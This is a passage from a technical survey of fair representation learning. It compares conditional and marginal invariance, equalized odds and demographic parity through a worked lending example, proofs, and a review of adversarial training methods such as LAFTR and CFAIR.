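| Group | Repayers with Z = 1 | Defaulters with Z = 1 | Share with Z = 1 | Would repay, among Z = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 0, base rate 60% | 480 of 600 | 80 of 400 | 56% | 86% |
| Group 1, base rate 30% | 240 of 300 | 140 of 700 | 38% | 63% |
| Group 1, base rate 50% | 400 of 500 | 100 of 500 | 50% | 80% |

The true and false positive rates stay at 80% and 20%. The parity gap and the meaning of Z = 1 both change, so a lender that relies on either has to measure it again.

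Parikh and colleagues tested this by training encoders on data with equal base rates and evaluating them on data with increasingly unequal ones. With marginal invariance, the parity gap rose from 0.02 to 0.19. With conditional invariance, the equalized-odds gap stayed small, falling from 0.05 to 0.03, while the parity gap rose from 0.01 to 0.32.

Asiaee and Aryan consider the assumption that P(X | Y, A) stays the same most plausible when the change comes from baseline risk or exposure. It fails if a recession bankrupts people with excellent credit histories, because defaulters then look different from earlier defaulters. It also fails if a new branch attracts a different sort of repayer. *Impossibility results for fair representations* (Lechner, Ben-David and colleagues, 2021) shows that, without this assumption, almost any classifier that is neither constant nor perfect will badly violate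 equalized odds in some population of the same kinds of people with the same labelling rule.

### A different label on a later task

Conditional invariance is guaranteed only for the label used to define the classes. Suppose Z = Y for repayment, and another team at the bank uses Z to predict who will open a savings account. If opening an account is unrelated to repayment within each group, then among future account holders Z = 1 for 60% of group 0 and 30% of group 1. A head that predicts an account when Z = 1 therefore has a 30-point gap in true positive rates between the groups, even though Z satisfies conditional invariance for repayment.

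Training on both labels may not solve the problem. Lechner and colleagues prove that no representation can allow perfect prediction of two different labels and also ensure equalized odds for every head on both, unless each label has equal base rates. Call the labels Y and W. If Z allows perfect prediction of W, then one available head outputs W itself, and equalized odds with respect to Y requires W ⊥ A | Y. Swapping the labels gives Y ⊥ A | W. Now sort each group into four cells according to Y and W. The condition W ⊥ A | Y fixes the ratio between cells that share a value of Y, and Y ⊥ A | W fixes the ratio between cells that share a value of W. All four cells must then make up the same proportions of both groups, so the base rates are equal. (There are degenerate exceptions, such as a W that is simply the opposite of Y.)

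The theorem requires perfect accuracy on both labels, which few real tasks allow. According to Matsui Smola and Smola, the best compromise for a whole family of tasks is still an open question.

Conditional invariance can also remove information that a later task needs. Parikh and colleagues describe a disease that tends to be more severe in one group. An encoder that makes all patients with the disease look alike across groups must give the same Z to patients in different groups who differ in severity. A doctor who later used Z to judge severity would misjudge it in at least one group.

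The experiments on transfer mostly measure demographic parity, so they are only indirect evidence about equalized odds. In 2024, *Back to the Drawing Board for Fair Representation Learning* tested five methods that learn from a single label, using census data and health records with four further labels each. The methods did reasonably well on labels closely related to the training label and much worse on weakly related ones. On the health records, some representations led to larger parity gaps than a classifier trained on the original data with no attempt at fairness. One of the methods did reasonably well when trained directly on each new label, so the labels themselves were not too hard.

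Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference*. They compared six earlier methods on health records, with gender as A, and predicted patients' age from representations, some of which had been trained on a measure of illness. Three of the methods exceeded their parity limits more often than they had on the illness label. Zhao and colleagues' method, which aims at conditional invariance, was among the three least accurate methods. Luo and colleagues' own method tests a representation on held-out data before releasing it, and kept the parity gap within the chosen limit in at least 90% of runs. To run such a test for equalized odds on a new label, a designer would need at least some examples of that label.

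### The best attainable trade-off

A perfect representation satisfies conditional invariance without losing accuracy, but it requires an input that determines Y. Suppose the long credit histories of group 0 allow a true positive rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 5%, while the thin files of group 1 allow only 80% and 20%. Retraining the encoder cannot make group 1's files more informative, so equalizing the rates requires making predictions for group 0 less accurate.

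Matsui Smola and Smola found this pattern in income and criminal-justice data. They searched for the decision rule with the largest TPR − FPR among those with exactly equal error rates across groups, allowing a separate, partly random cut-off for each group. In all 30 combinations of dataset and random split, the best rule did as well as any cut-off rule could in the harder-to-predict group, and all of the loss in performance was in the other group.

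In *Separation-Utility Pareto Frontier*, Xu (2026) gives a general account of the trade-off for predictors that may use A as well as X. Usefulness is I(Ŷ;Y), the information in the prediction about the label, and the violation is I(Ŷ;A | Y), which can also serve as a training penalty. The frontier is the greatest usefulness available at each level of violation. If a designer may pick at random between predictors and record which one made each prediction, the frontier is concave, so each further cut in the violation reduces usefulness by at least as much as the previous cut of the same size. Mixing two predictors is enough to get arbitrarily close to any point on the frontier.

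This part of the result needs only technical conditions. In Xu's test on bank records, the frontier was very steep near zero, so tolerating a very small violation recovered almost all the usefulness lost by removing dependence entirely.

Xu makes two stronger assumptions to determine how useful a predictor with zero violation can be. The input already satisfies X ⊥ A | Y, and every class contains people from every group. The best predictor with zero violation is then exactly as useful as the best predictor that ignores A. To see why, take a predictor f(X, A) with zero violation and give it the same group, a₀, for everyone. Within each class, both the inputs X and the original outputs f(X, A) have the same distribution in every group. The altered predictor f(X, a₀) therefore has the same distribution of outputs in each class as the original, and is equally useful without using anyone's actual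 group.

If the lender knew only the starting encoder's bit and each applicant's group, it could give each applicant one of the four true repayment rates: 86%, 63%, 27% or 10%. That score would be calibrated by group and hold about 0.32 bits of information about repayment, compared with about 0.28 for the encoder's bit alone, but it would reveal the applicant's group.

The assumption X ⊥ A | Y is strong. If it holds, every encoder that does not receive A is already conditionally invariant. *An Information Geometric Approach to Fairness with Equalized Odds Constraint* (Zamani, Özgür and Skoglund, 2025) also makes this assumption. It derives approximate formulas for a useful representation when the encoder receives neither A nor Y directly and Z is allowed only a weak relationship with A. Xu acknowledges that raw data may not satisfy the assumption. In lending, the assumption would mean that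 repayers from the two groups have the same distribution of postcodes and work histories. Xu's result at zero violation therefore measures how much accuracy a lender loses by not using A itself, and does not measure how much it loses by removing the proxies for A.

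## Is conditional invariance the stronger requirement?

One condition is logically stronger than another if everything that meets the first also meets the second, but not the reverse. Conditional invariance looks stronger than marginal invariance in this sense. Marginal invariance requires the lender's encoder to give the groups the same distribution of Z, while conditional invariance requires this separately among repayers and among defaulters. Since each group consists of its repayers and its defaulters, it seems that an encoder that meets both of these requirements must also be marginally invariant.

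The last step also assumes that both groups contain repayers and defaulters in the same proportions. Li, Gong and colleagues (2018) state this assumption in *Domain Generalization via Conditional Invariant Representations*. They train models on several data sources, which correspond to A, so that the models will work on new sources. They write that if every source has the same class shares, conditional invariance implies marginal invariance, "but not vice versa", and that the implication no longer holds when the shares differ.

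Reimers and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Learning an Unbiased Classifier from Biased Data via Conditional Adversarial Debiasing*, call marginal invariance "too strict" and prove that, for the kind of biased image data they study, the best classifier satisfies only conditional invariance. This is consistent with Li and colleagues' implication, which assumes equal class shares, because Reimers and colleagues study data in which A and Y are correlated.

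### Neither implies the other

Let A and Y be the results of two fair coin flips, and let Z be their exclusive-or, which is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. Z is 1 half the time whatever A is, so Z ⊥ A. But anyone who knows both Z and Y can work out A exactly, because Z = A when Y = 0 and Z = 1 − A when Y = 1. TV is therefore 0, while TV₁ and TV₀ are both 1, the largest possible value. An earlier example, in which the encoder gave Z = 1 to repayers in one group and defaulters in the other, used the same construction.

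This Z doesn't help predict Y, but marginal invariance can hold without conditional invariance even when Z does. Suppose half of each group would repay. The encoder gives Z = 1 to 90% of repayers and 10% of defaulters in group 0, but to 70% of repayers and 30% of defaulters in group 1. Half of each group then has Z = 1, so marginal invariance holds. Z helps predict Y in both groups, but the true and false positive rates each differ by 20 points between them.

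For the other direction, recall that in the original loan table Z = Y satisfies conditional invariance but not marginal invariance.

| Example | Z = 1 among everyone (group 0, group 1) | Z = 1 among Y = 1 | Z = 1 among Y = 0 | Invariance that holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusive-or | 50%, 50% | 100%, 0% | 0%, 100% | Marginal only |
| Equal base rates, unequal accuracy | 50%, 50% | 90%, 70% | 10%, 30% | Marginal only |
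| Z = Y in the loan table | 60%, 30% | 100%, 100% | 0%, 0% | Conditional only |

### Equal class shares make it stronger

If A and Y are independent, conditional invariance does imply marginal invariance. To prove it, split each group into its classes:

P(Z ∈ S | A = a) = Σ_y P(Z ∈ S | Y = y, A = a) · P(Y = y | A = a)

where Σ_y means the sum over all classes. Under conditional invariance the first factor is the same for every group, and if A ⊥ Y the second factor is too. The sum is then the same for every group, which is marginal invariance. The proof works for any number of classes and groups. Since the table's first two examples have equal base rates and satisfy only marginal invariance, the reverse implication fails even here. This is the exact sense in which conditional invariance is stronger.

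The implication also holds approximately. The previous section derived I(Z;A) ≤ I(Y;A) + I(Z;A | Y). When A and Y are independent, I(Y;A) is zero, so an encoder leaks no more about A overall than it does within classes. The reverse can fail badly. In the exclusive-or example, Z contains no information about A overall but a full bit within each class.

Suppose the distribution of Z in each group and class stays fixed while the class shares vary, with both groups always having the same shares. Conditional invariance is equivalent to marginal invariance in every population this produces. The proof above shows that conditional invariance implies marginal invariance in all of them. The converse holds because one of these populations contains only repayers and another only defaulters, and marginal invariance in those two is conditional invariance. Marginal invariance in a single population does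 not guarantee conditional invariance. The encoder that gives Z = 1 to 90% of repayers and 10% of defaulters in group 0, and to 70% and 30% in group 1, is marginally invariant when half of each group would repay. If 60% of each group would repay, it gives Z = 1 to 58% of group 0 and 54% of group 1.

When the actual class shares differ, Li and colleagues weight every class equally before comparing the sources as a whole, so that conditional invariance again implies marginal invariance. For the lender's starting encoder, equal weights change the shares of 56% and 38% to 50% in both groups.

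### Two classes with unequal base rates

With a binary label, both invariances can hold only if A or Z is independent of Y. So if the base rates differ across groups, a representation that satisfies both is useless for predicting the label.

Suppose that both hold, and pick any set S of values of Z. Let s₁ be the share of repayers with Z in S and s₀ the share of defaulters. By conditional invariance these shares are the same in both groups, so the share of group a with Z in S is

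π_a · s₁ + (1 − π_a) · s₀

Marginal invariance makes this the same for both groups. Subtracting one group's expression from the other's gives

(π₀ − π₁) · (s₁ − s₀) = 0

If the base rates differ, s₁ must equal s₀. Since S could be any set, Z has the same distribution among repayers as among defaulters, so it contains no information about Y. With more than two groups, the proof needs only two whose base rates differ. The formula for the parity gap in the previous section, |π₀ − π₁| · |TPR − FPR|, is the same result for a single head.

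Whether conditional invariance implies marginal invariance depends on the population. It does when base rates are equal across groups. When there are two classes and base rates differ between groups, a conditionally invariant representation can be marginally invariant only if it carries no information about the class.

Statisticians know the general property behind this theorem as weak transitivity. Becker, Geiger and Meek (2013), in *Perfect Tree-like Markovian Distributions*, use it to study which independence relations a graph can represent. In the notation used here, weak transitivity says that if Z ⊥ A and Z ⊥ A | Y, then Z ⊥ Y or A ⊥ Y. It holds for discrete variables when Y is binary, however many values Z and A have. It also holds when all three variables are jointly normal, which could roughly describe a task with age as A and the logarithm of income as Y. For normal variables, the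 covariance of Z and A with Y held fixed is

cov(Z, A) − cov(Z, Y) · cov(Y, A) / var(Y)

If this and cov(Z, A) are both zero, one of the covariances in the product must also be zero, and jointly normal variables with zero covariance are independent.

### Three classes can satisfy both

The theorem fails with three classes. Suppose another lender distinguishes applicants who would pay on time, pay late or default, and the encoder sets Z = 1 only for those who would default.

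| Group | On time (Z = 0) | Late (Z = 0) | Default (Z = 1) | Share with Z = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A = 0 | 500 | 250 | 250 | 25% |
| A = 1 | 250 | 500 | 250 | 25% |

Marginal invariance holds because a quarter of each group has Z = 1, and conditional invariance holds because everyone in a class has the same Z. Both hold even though the class shares differ between the groups and Z identifies every defaulter and removes 0.81 of the 1.56 bits of uncertainty about Y.

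What changes with a third class is the equation from the proof. Write δ_y for the share of group 0 in class y minus the share of group 1 in that class. If conditional invariance holds, marginal invariance also requires

Σ_y δ_y · P(Z ∈ S | Y = y) = 0 for every S

The differences δ_y always add up to zero. With two classes, one difference is therefore the negative of the other, and unless both are zero, the two classes must have the same distribution of Z. In the three-class example, the differences are 1/4, −1/4 and 0, so the equation requires Z to have the same distribution for on-time and late payers but places no restriction on defaulters. A representation that identified all three classes perfectly would not satisfy the equation, because that would require every δ_y to be zero.

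Adding groups restricts Z further. Suppose that in a third group a quarter would pay on time, a quarter would pay late and half would default. Comparing this group with group 0 shows that on-time payers and defaulters must have the same distribution of Z. All three classes must now have the same distribution, so Z is again useless for predicting repayment.

*Qualitative Evaluation of Associations by the Transitivity of the Association Signs* (Jiang, Ding and Geng, 2014) reproduces a table of this kind from a 1963 work by Birch, with 28 cases in two groups of 14. In the present notation, the three classes contain 6, 3 and 5 people in one group and 3, 6 and 5 in the other. In both groups, Z = 1 for two-thirds of each of the first two classes and a fifth of the third, or half of the group overall. Both invariances can therefore hold even when Z does not identify the third class perfectly.

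The three-class lender is also a counterexample to a corollary in Parikh and colleagues. They state that marginal invariance is incompatible with separation for a binary label, then extend the claim "even for multiple classes" if the class shares differ. Separation means R ⊥ A | Y, where R is the model's score or prediction. In the lender example, class shares differ, but any score computed from Z is independent of A both overall and within each class.

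In their proof, they conclude that equal prediction rates must produce different true or false positive rates in groups where the class shares differ. This is right if a false positive rate combines all the other classes. For example, a head that predicts "on time" whenever Z = 0 makes that prediction for 250 of the 500 people in group 0 who would not pay on time (50%) and 500 of the 750 in group 1 (67%). But separation compares the groups separately for late payers and for defaulters, and in both groups the head predicts "on time" for all late payers and no defaulters. The combined rates differ only because late payers make up a larger share of the people in group 1 who would not pay on time.

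Read literally, the corollary is true but trivial, because it assumes that the score is not independent of A, which already rules out marginal invariance. The two-class theorem instead needs the assumption that the score is not independent of Y. Under that assumption, the corollary's separate claim that conditional invariance is incompatible with demographic parity must also be restricted to two classes. The experiments are unaffected because they all use binary labels.

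Nguyen and colleagues prove a similar-sounding result that has no three-class exception, because they use "conditional alignment" for a different condition. They require P(Y | Z) to be the same in every group, or Y ⊥ A | Z, which is close to calibration by group. Together with marginal invariance, this gives

P(Y = y | A = a) = Σ_z P(Y = y | Z = z) · P(Z = z)

The right-hand side does not depend on a, so the class shares must be the same for every a, however many classes there are. If they differ, even a constant Z fails, although it always satisfies both Z ⊥ A and Z ⊥ A | Y.

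An expansion used by Wang, Loog and van Gemert (2020), in *Respecting Domain Relations*, connects these conditions. By Bayes' rule,

P(Y | Z, A) = P(Z | Y, A) · P(Y | A) / P(Z | A)

Conditional invariance removes A from the first term on the right, and marginal invariance removes it from the denominator, but the class shares P(Y | A) remain. In the three-class example, among people with Z = 0, two-thirds of group 0 would pay on time, but only one-third of group 1 would. A head that predicts "on time" for everyone with Z = 0 and "default" for everyone else misclassifies 25% of group 0 and 50% of group 1, even though its input satisfies both invariances.

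### What "too strict" means

Reimers and colleagues call marginal invariance too strict because it rules out good classifiers. One of their examples is a classifier trained to tell cats from dogs on pictures in which fur colour, their A, is correlated with the animal. As in the example of Z = Y, a classifier that ignores colour and gets every animal right still makes predictions that correlate with colour, because the labels do. Reimers and colleagues prove that, for linear relationships, the covariance between the best prediction and A is nonzero in biased training data but zero once the label is held fixed.

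Any representation Z that determines Y has this problem, because it must reveal at least as much about A as Y does, so I(Z;A) ≥ I(Y;A). In *Rethinking Disentanglement under Dependent Factors of Variation*, Almudévar and Ortega (2024) give the example of a representation that records only that a fruit is banana-shaped, which also suggests that it is yellow. They therefore define removing a nuisance variable conditionally, as I(Z;A | Y) = 0.

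They also consider a stricter condition, minimality, which requires I(Z;X | Y) = 0. Once Y is known, Z gives no further information about the input, so conditional invariance holds for every attribute that can affect Z only through X, whether or not it has been recorded. For a deterministic encoder, minimality means everyone in a class has the same Z. The lender's starting encoder satisfies conditional invariance for A but not minimality, because it gives Z = 1 to some repayers and Z = 0 to others.

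Wang and colleagues consider both invariances too strict. They would allow representations from different sources to lie in different parts of the space, as long as each value of Z has the same most likely label in every source. The starting encoder meets this condition because, in both groups, most applicants with Z = 1 would repay and most with Z = 0 would default.

When class shares differ between groups, conditional invariance does not guarantee even that the most likely label for a given Z is the same in both. If the base rate in group 1 were 10%, the same encoder would still be conditionally invariant, but only 31% of the people with Z = 1 in that group would repay. Z = 1 would then predict repayment in one group and default in the other. With equal class shares, conditional invariance does guarantee agreement, because none of the three terms in the Bayes expansion then depends on A.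 Marginal invariance gives no such guarantee. In the exclusive-or example, Z = 1 means Y = 1 in one group and Y = 0 in the other.

### When each class contains only one group

Reimers and colleagues mention a training set in which all the dogs have bright fur and all the cats have dark fur. Conditional invariance compares bright dogs with dark dogs and bright cats with dark cats, but this set has no dark dogs or bright cats. Every representation therefore satisfies the condition, including one that records only fur colour. I(Z;A | Y) can never exceed H(A | Y), the uncertainty about A that remains once Y is known, and here H(A | Y) is zero because the class determines the fur colour.

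Because colour and animal determine each other in these data, any Z that is independent of colour is also independent of the animal, so only useless representations satisfy marginal invariance. Marginal invariance is therefore as strong as a requirement can be without ruling out every representation. Conditional invariance is the weakest possible requirement, since every representation satisfies it. Neither helps an encoder learn about animals instead of colours. A classifier based only on colour would satisfy conditional invariance and label every training image correctly.

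The earlier argument that conditional invariance survives a change in base rates covers only combinations of group and class that were present when the condition held. If the training data contained no dark dogs, training placed no restriction on how the encoder should represent them, which becomes a problem when one appears. Conditional invariance therefore needs every group to appear in every class, which Xu also assumed when analyzing the best attainable trade-off. If a group is missing from just one class, the condition does not constrain the encoder in that class but still does in the others.

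A group that is present but rare within a class causes a milder form of the problem. Suppose that 990 of 1,000 people in group 0 would repay, but only 10 of 1,000 in group 1. The representation Z = A, which reveals everyone's group, has a conditional mutual information of only 0.08 bits, because the label alone identifies the group for 99% of people. A penalty that averages over everyone would therefore be small despite the violation. TV₁ and TV₀ would both equal 1, which reveals the violation, but each estimate would depend on the 10 people from the rarer group in that class. Parikh and colleagues cite breast cancer as an extreme case of unequal base rates. It presents the same difficulty, because comparing male and female patients depends on the few men who have the disease.

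### Other meanings of "stronger"

Conditional invariance imposes more constraints than marginal invariance, but it guarantees marginal invariance only when base rates are equal. For the lender's one-bit representation, four numbers describe an encoder's behaviour: the shares of repayers and defaulters with Z = 1 in each group. Marginal invariance imposes one equation on these numbers and leaves three free choices, while conditional invariance imposes two equations and leaves two. In this sense, conditional invariance is more restrictive at any base rates, provided that every group appears in every class. With equal base rates, the conditionally invariant encoders are a subset of the marginally invariant ones. With unequal base rates, the only encoders that satisfy both conditions are those with equal true and false positive rates, which are useless for predicting repayment.

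Under conditional invariance, the number of constraints grows with the number of classes. With two groups and ten classes, it requires ten comparisons of distributions, while marginal invariance requires one. Nguyen and colleagues object that some class-wise methods scale poorly for this reason.

"Stronger" can also refer to the guarantee, which is equalized odds for conditional invariance and demographic parity for marginal invariance. When A and Y are independent, conditional invariance gives both. Otherwise the choice depends partly on how trustworthy the labels are. People who distrust the labels have a reason to prefer marginal invariance, which does not use them. Parikh and colleagues' conclusion that there is no reason to prefer it, even given the drawbacks of conditional invariance, is therefore too strong as a general rule. They themselves allow that invariance methods may help when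 new data have no labels.

Conditional invariance is also harder to achieve from a limited sample, because each comparison uses only one class. With the lender's 2,000 applicants, the difference between the groups' shares with Z = 1 has a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points overall and about 2.8 points among repayers alone. In a cell of 80 people, a single rate of 80% has a standard error of about 4.5 points. Li and colleagues warn that an encoder trained to match small classes can easily overfit, matching the groups in the sample but not among new people. They add their equally weighted overall comparison partly to steady the estimates. In Parikh and colleagues' experiments, the class-conditional method reduced the equalized-odds gap on four of five tabular datasets. On the fifth, where one group's stratum had fewer than 80 rows, the gap rose from 0.20 to 0.28.

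## Adversarial penalties applied class by class

The adversary in the standard game receives the representation Z but not the label Y, so it cannot distinguish a difference between repayers in the two groups from a difference that arises only because one group has more repayers. To train for conditional invariance, the designer has to include Y in the game.

### What the best adversary's loss measures

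An adversary that never receives Y penalises I(Z;A), so its penalty disappears when Z is marginally invariant. *FairITR* (2026), a method that learns rules for assigning people to treatments, uses such an adversary. The lender's starting encoder already satisfies conditional invariance, but this adversary would still penalise it for the 0.024 bits of information Z contains about A overall.

Suppose instead that each class y has its own adversary, d_y, which trains only on people in that class. The lowest cross-entropy d_y can reach is H(A | Z, Y = y). Weighting each adversary's loss by the share of people in its class gives

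Σ_y P(Y = y) · H(A | Z, Y = y) = H(A | Z, Y)

Adversaries that ignored Z and always output the group shares in their class would have a total loss of H(A | Y). The gap between the two totals is the conditional mutual information:

H(A | Y) − H(A | Z, Y) = I(Z;A | Y)

H(A | Y) depends only on the population, so the encoder cannot change it. Raising the best adversaries' loss therefore lowers I(Z;A | Y) by the same amount, and conditional invariance holds exactly when the loss reaches H(A | Y). For the lender, H(A | Y) is 0.918 bits among repayers and 0.946 among defaulters, or 0.933 on average. These are the target losses, rather than the 1 bit that would indicate marginal invariance.

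With an ideal head and ideal adversaries, the encoder minimises

H(Y | Z) − λ · H(A | Z, Y)

This objective differs from the one Xie and colleagues analysed only in the Y inside the second term, but that change removes the conflict they found between accuracy and invariance whenever A and Y are correlated. With class-wise adversaries, Z = Y minimises both terms for any λ, provided that the input determines Y. Under the marginal penalty, Z = Y adds 0.067λ bits to the lender's objective, while a constant Z loses all 0.993 bits of information about repayment. The constant Z therefore scores better than Z = Y once λ exceeds about 15.

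### Training the adversary on one class

The simplest class-wise design trains a single adversary on people with one value of the label:

min over g and h, max over d: L_Y(h(Z), Y) − λ · L_A(d(Z), A), with L_A averaged only over people with Y = 1

The adversary trains only on repayers, while the prediction head still trains on everyone. At the optimum, Z has the same distribution in both groups among repayers, so every head on Z satisfies equal opportunity. Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell (2018), in *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning*, credit this approach to Beutel, Chen, Zhao and Chi (2017).

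The penalty places no restriction on defaulters. The earlier encoder that gave Z = 1 to 56% of both groups by raising the share in group 1 gives Z = 1 to 80% of repayers in each group, so an adversary trained on repayers can predict the group no better than chance. An ordinary adversary would also be at chance, because the overall shares match. Yet 20% of defaulters in group 0 receive Z = 1, compared with 46% in group 1, so even using both adversaries together would not enforce equalized odds.

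### Giving the adversary the label

Zhang and colleagues cover both classes with one adversary, which receives the prediction and the true label:

min over g and h, max over d: L_Y(Ŷ, Y) − λ · L_A(d(Ŷ, Y), A)

Here Ŷ is the head's output probability, because a yes-or-no decision would pass no gradient back. They prove that if the best such adversary has a loss of H(A | Y), then Ŷ ⊥ A | Y, which is equalized odds. The proof is the derivation above with Ŷ in place of Z.

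The guarantee therefore covers only one head. Suppose Z has two components, one holding an acceptable loan decision and the other the applicant's group. The output of a head that reads only the first component does not help this adversary predict the group, but another head could read the second component and discriminate by group.

How the label enters the adversary also matters. In the exclusive-or example, Z = A in one class and Z = 1 − A in the other. A logistic regression with a term for Z and a term for Y must use the same slope for Z in both classes. The best slope is zero, so the regression predicts A no better than chance. If it also receives the product of Z and Y, it can fit a different slope in each class and recover A exactly. Zhang and colleagues build such products into their adversary, which receives s, s·Y and s·(1 − Y), where s is a sharpened version of the predicted probability.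 A network with a hidden layer can learn the interaction without being given the product, if training goes well.

They also change the update. Write u for the gradient of L_Y and v for the gradient of L_A with respect to the predictor's weights θ. The update is

θ ← θ − η (u − proj_v u − αv)

where proj_v u is the part of u that lies along v, and α plays the role of λ. Without the projection, a step that improves the prediction can also make A easier to guess. Removing that part leaves a step that, to a first approximation, does not affect the adversary's loss, and the last term then raises it.

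Madras, Creager and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations*, give the adversary the representation itself, so that the guarantee extends to every head. Their method is called LAFTR. For equalized odds, its adversary minimises

L_A = Σ over a and y of (the average of |d(Z, Y) − A| among people with A = a and Y = y)

The loss takes a separate average in each of the four cells of group and class, so a small cell counts as much as a large one. The best adversary's two averages in class y sum to 1 − TV_y, so its total loss is 2 − TV₁ − TV₀. An encoder that raises this loss to 2 achieves conditional invariance. Madras and colleagues prove that the best adversary's performance bounds the combined gap in false positive and false negative rates for any head.

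Their experiments support giving the adversary Z instead of Ŷ. They trained encoders on health records from more than 60,000 patients, with age as A, and then trained ordinary heads to predict ten other medical labels. LAFTR reduced the equalized-odds gap by about 20% on average, relative to a model trained directly on each label without fairness constraints. An adversary that received only predictions and labels performed about as well as an ordinary fairness penalty, which was no fairer on the new labels than no penalty at all.

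LAFTR's adversary needs the label Y as an input, which is easy to miss because the paper mentions it in a footnote. Averaging over cells does not replace it. The earlier encoder gives Z = 1 to 90% of repayers and 10% of defaulters in group 0, but to 70% and 30% in group 1. Without the label, the adversary must use the same rule in both classes. Guessing group 0 when Z = 1 gains 20 points among repayers and loses 20 among defaulters, so it can do no better than chance. With the label, it can reverse its guess for defaulters and gain 20 points in each class.

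In the experiments of Zhao and colleagues, the LAFTR adversary takes the 60 units of the representation as input, and they do not mention giving it the label. Xu, Cui and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic Decision Making with Conditional Fairness*, also write LAFTR's loss with an adversary that depends only on Z. Without the label, the adversary enforces only that the groups match after the classes are weighted equally, so part of LAFTR's disadvantage in these comparisons may come from this omission.

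### One adversary per class

Zhao and colleagues' method, CFAIR, uses two adversaries, d₀ for people with Y = 0 and d₁ for people with Y = 1:

min over g and h, max over d₀ and d₁: BER(Ŷ, Y) − λ · [BER₀(d₀(Z), A) + BER₁(d₁(Z), A)]

BER_y is the balanced error rate of the adversary tested in class y. Its lowest value is 1 − TV_y, so the minimums for the two adversaries add up to 2 − TV₁ − TV₀, the same as for LAFTR's single adversary when it receives the label. The two penalties are therefore identical in theory. Two separate networks are equivalent to one network that uses Y to choose between two sets of weights.

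Error rates change in jumps as predictions cross a cut-off, so in CFAIR Zhao and colleagues replace them with a weighted cross-entropy, while LAFTR uses absolute differences. On census data, the version of CFAIR with an ordinary loss for Y reduced the equalized-odds gap more than LAFTR did. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the statistical efficiency of cross-entropy and to having two distinct adversaries, which compete more strongly than one. Madras and colleagues object that cross-entropy can misdirect the adversary when the groups are unequal in size. Weighting can address this problem.

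### When one group has no labels

In domain adaptation, A indicates the source of the data, and often only one source has labels. No designer can then sort everyone by Y. Long, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *Conditional Adversarial Domain Adaptation*, use the head's predictions instead. Let p be the vector of class probabilities that the head computes from Z. The adversary receives the outer product Z ⊗ p, which contains every component of Z multiplied by every component of p:

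min over g and h, max over d: L_Y(h(Z), Y) − λ · L_A(d(Z ⊗ p), A), with L_Y computed only on the labelled source

If the head is certain that an example belongs to class k, the product is a copy of Z in the kth block and zeros everywhere else, so even a linear adversary can use different weights for each class. Long and colleagues compare the product with a vector that places Z and p side by side. The average of that vector contains only the overall averages of Z and p, while the average of the product, when predictions are certain, reflects the average of Z within each class. Because uncertain predictions are a poor guide to class, Long and colleagues also propose a variant that gives more weight to examples with confident predictions.

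The method's optimum is marginal invariance, although its description as matching the joint distribution of representations and predictions suggests a form of conditional invariance. The head computes p from Z, so p adds no information to Z. Summing the blocks of the product recovers Z, because the probabilities sum to 1. The product therefore carries the same information as Z, and an ideal adversary's lowest loss is H(A | Z). The product can help a limited adversary detect mismatches between classes, but the adversary still cannot detect that two sources have opposite labels at the same Z. With true labels in place of p, the lowest loss would be H(A | Z, Y), and the optimum would be conditional invariance.

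The following table shows the results of applying the best adversary of each kind to three one-bit encoders from earlier examples, assuming that the head's prediction is Z and that LAFTR's adversary receives the label.

| What the adversary receives | Starting encoder | Group 1 raised to 56% | Equal base rates, unequal accuracy | Optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z, everyone | Penalty | None | None | Z ⊥ A |
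| Z, repayers only | None | None | Penalty | Z ⊥ A given Y = 1 |
| Ŷ and Y (Zhang and colleagues) | None | Penalty | Penalty | Ŷ ⊥ A given Y |
| Z and Y, averaged over cells (LAFTR) | None | Penalty | Penalty | Z ⊥ A given Y |
| Z, one adversary per class (CFAIR) | None | Penalty | Penalty | Z ⊥ A given Y |
| Z ⊗ p (Long and colleagues) | Penalty | None | None | Z ⊥ A |

### The training loop for one adversary per class

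For the lender, training with two adversaries runs as follows.

1. Draw a batch of people whose X, A and Y are all known.
2. Compute Z = g(X) and the prediction h(Z) for everyone in the batch.
3. Send Z to d₁ for each repayer and to d₀ for each defaulter. The label decides where Z goes, so neither adversary needs Y as an input.
4. Compute L_Y over the whole batch, and each adversary's cross-entropy, L₁ or L₀, over its own part.
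5. Combine the adversaries' losses as L_A = w₁L₁ + w₀L₀. If the weights are the class shares, L_A estimates H(A | Z, Y) when the adversaries are at their best.
6. Move the head's weights a small step against the gradient of L_Y, and each adversary's weights a small step against the gradient of its own loss.
7. Update the encoder's weights as in the standard game, using the combined L_A.
8. Repeat from step 1. When training ends, test the encoder with a new probe within each class.

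Zhao and colleagues use a gradient reversal layer to carry out steps 6 and 7 together. For their census data, they used batches of 512, a representation of 60 units, adversaries with 50 hidden units, 100 passes through the data, and values of λ from 0.1 to 1,000.

Madras and colleagues alternate between the two sets of updates instead, as Edwards and Storkey did. Xie and colleagues note that alternating gives more control over the balance between the networks, but they chose gradient reversal because another team had found it easier to optimise.

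### An adversary that is too weak or too slow

As with the marginal penalty, an adversary short of its best understates what the encoder reveals. The true amount is the sum of two parts:

I(Z;A | Y) = [H(A | Y) − L_A] + [L_A − H(A | Z, Y)]

The designer can measure the first part. The second, how far the adversaries' loss is from the best possible, is unknown. An adversary that ignores Z and learns only how common each group is in each class has a loss of exactly H(A | Y), so on a training chart the result looks the same as perfect conditional invariance.

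Zhang and colleagues anticipated this failure and set a minimum strength for the sharpening in their adversary, because an adversary that ignored the prediction could settle into a local minimum that is difficult to leave. Even so, training often produced models closer to demographic parity than to equalized odds. They had more success when they increased α with the square root of the number of training steps and made the step size inversely proportional to the number of steps. The gaps in both error rates then fell to about one percentage point or less. They still describe the method as "often touchy" because poor settings make it diverge quickly. Their convergence proof assumes a loss that is convex in the adversary's weights and concave in the predictor's, which they acknowledge is not true of most neural networks.

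Elazar and Goldberg used fresh probes to show that an adversary can end at chance while A is still recoverable. *Controllable Guarantees for Fair Outcomes via Contrastive Information Estimation* (2021) found the same for two adversarial methods whose inventors had reported almost perfect invariance on census data. Long and colleagues point out that, in theory too, fully confusing the adversary does not guarantee that two distributions are similar.

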